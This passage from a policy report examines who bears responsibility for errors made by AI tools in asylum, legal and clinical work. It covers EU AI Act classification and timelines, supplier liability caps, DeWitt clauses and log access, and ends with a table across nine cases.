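The exemption for summaries is hard to justify. The Commission exempts software that sorts an asylum file only if it neither ranks nor omits documents, but a summary must omit things, and the choice of what to omit can decide a case. A tool like the Home Office's interview summariser might escape the high-risk duties in an EU country. The Home Office's policy search tool might not, because the Commission includes tools that analyse information about an applicant's country when the analysis bears on the decision. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

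None of the high-risk duties apply yet, because in July the EU postponed their August 2026 start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities that already use high-risk systems have until August 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

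The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It also relaxed a duty that matters for checking, so organisations that previously had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough to use it now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Once the high-risk duties apply, people will have a right to know that an Annex III system is helping to make a decision about them. Regulators will be able to fine companies that break the rules, but those fines will not compensate anyone. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so injured people will still have to rely on negligence and product law.

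### What suppliers leave to the user

Suppliers use contracts to limit their liability to customers. OpenAI's US terms of use from December 2024, for example, capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the customer's last 12 months of fees. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, about 0.2% of the $109,700 penalty in Oregon for false citations. OpenAI also warned users not to treat the output as their only source of truth and required them to check it.

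Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not limit liability for malpractice in advance unless the client has independent legal advice. A lawyer could therefore owe a client the full loss from an AI error and recover almost none of it from a supplier whose contract limits its own liability.

Hospitals have more bargaining power. NHS England advises them to set out in the contract what they and the supplier are each liable for, including errors caused by templates the hospital wrote itself. UK law prevents a supplier from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, but a patient would still have to prove that the supplier owed them a duty of care and was careless.

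Some software licences include a DeWitt clause, which forbids customers to publish test results without the supplier's permission. The name comes from David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database tests in the 1980s displeased Oracle. Under such a clause, a hospital that discovers a high error rate may be unable to warn others. Suppliers can reasonably object that a badly designed test, or one of an old version, may mislead people. A better contract would let the customer publish its results with the method and the version tested, and give the supplier a chance to reply.

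Customers also need access to logs. A hospital trying to find out why a summary omitted an allergy needs the source notes, the passages the software retrieved, the instructions to the model, the unedited draft and the doctor's changes. Suppliers may want to protect trade secrets or avoid storing sensitive data, but the hospital can keep most of these records in its own system.

Suppliers have good reasons for leaving the final decision with the user. A lawyer knows the client's circumstances and a doctor has examined the patient, while the supplier usually knows neither the client nor the patient. Users also choose what to ask and may ignore warnings. A supplier that accepted unlimited liability would have to charge more, and one that took over professional decisions might need a licence to practise law or medicine. Medical-device rules add another incentive. In all the MHRA's examples of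 scribes that are not devices, a clinician reviews the output, so a company that told doctors they need not check could bring its product under regulation.

Those reasons justify leaving the decision with the user, but not making the user pay the whole cost of a software fault. A doctor who corrects one wrong drug name cannot know that the same error has appeared in 50 other clinics, and cannot repair the model. If customers report errors, the supplier can see that the error is repeated and repair the model. It would be fairer for suppliers to pay for faults they knew about or should have found in testing, and for customers to pay when they skip agreed checks.

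### Responsibility in the nine cases

The table gives the usual position in each case. The column on who pays includes people who bear a loss without compensation.

| Case | Who can detect an error | Who can correct it | Who pays | Is the affected person told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding | The party reviewing its files, by sampling; its opponent only through visible gaps | That party, or a judge who orders more review | The reviewing party if caught; otherwise its opponent | Opponents may learn the method through an agreement or court order, but seldom what it missed |
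| Serious Fraud Office disclosure | Prosecutors and technical staff; the defence if it knows how the search works | Prosecutors, or an appeal court after conviction | Taxpayers and defendants | Sometimes, after a fault comes to light |
| Asylum summaries | Caseworkers and specialists; applicants could if they saw the summary | Caseworkers or appeal judges | Applicants, and taxpayers who fund appeals | No |
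| Legal research | The lawyer, the opponent or the judge | The lawyer, or the court | The lawyer in penalties, the client in delay | Not routinely |
| Watson for Oncology | A cancer specialist | The treating doctor | The hospital or its insurer if negligent; otherwise the patient | It depended on the doctor |
| Hospital summaries | A doctor or auditor who rereads the record | The signing doctor; the supplier for repeated faults | The hospital or its insurer if negligent; otherwise the patient | Not routinely |
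| AI scribes | The doctor who was present, or a patient who reads the note | The doctor or clinic; the supplier for repeated faults | The health provider or its insurer if negligent; otherwise the patient | Patients should know about the scribe, but some learn only afterwards |
| Trial screening | Researchers who reread rejected records | Trial staff, while enrolment is open | The patient, who loses a chance to take part | No |
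| Systematic reviews | The review's authors, or other researchers who repeat the work | The authors and publisher | The review team in extra work; patients if a guideline is wrong | Readers may see a disclosure of AI use; patients rarely do |
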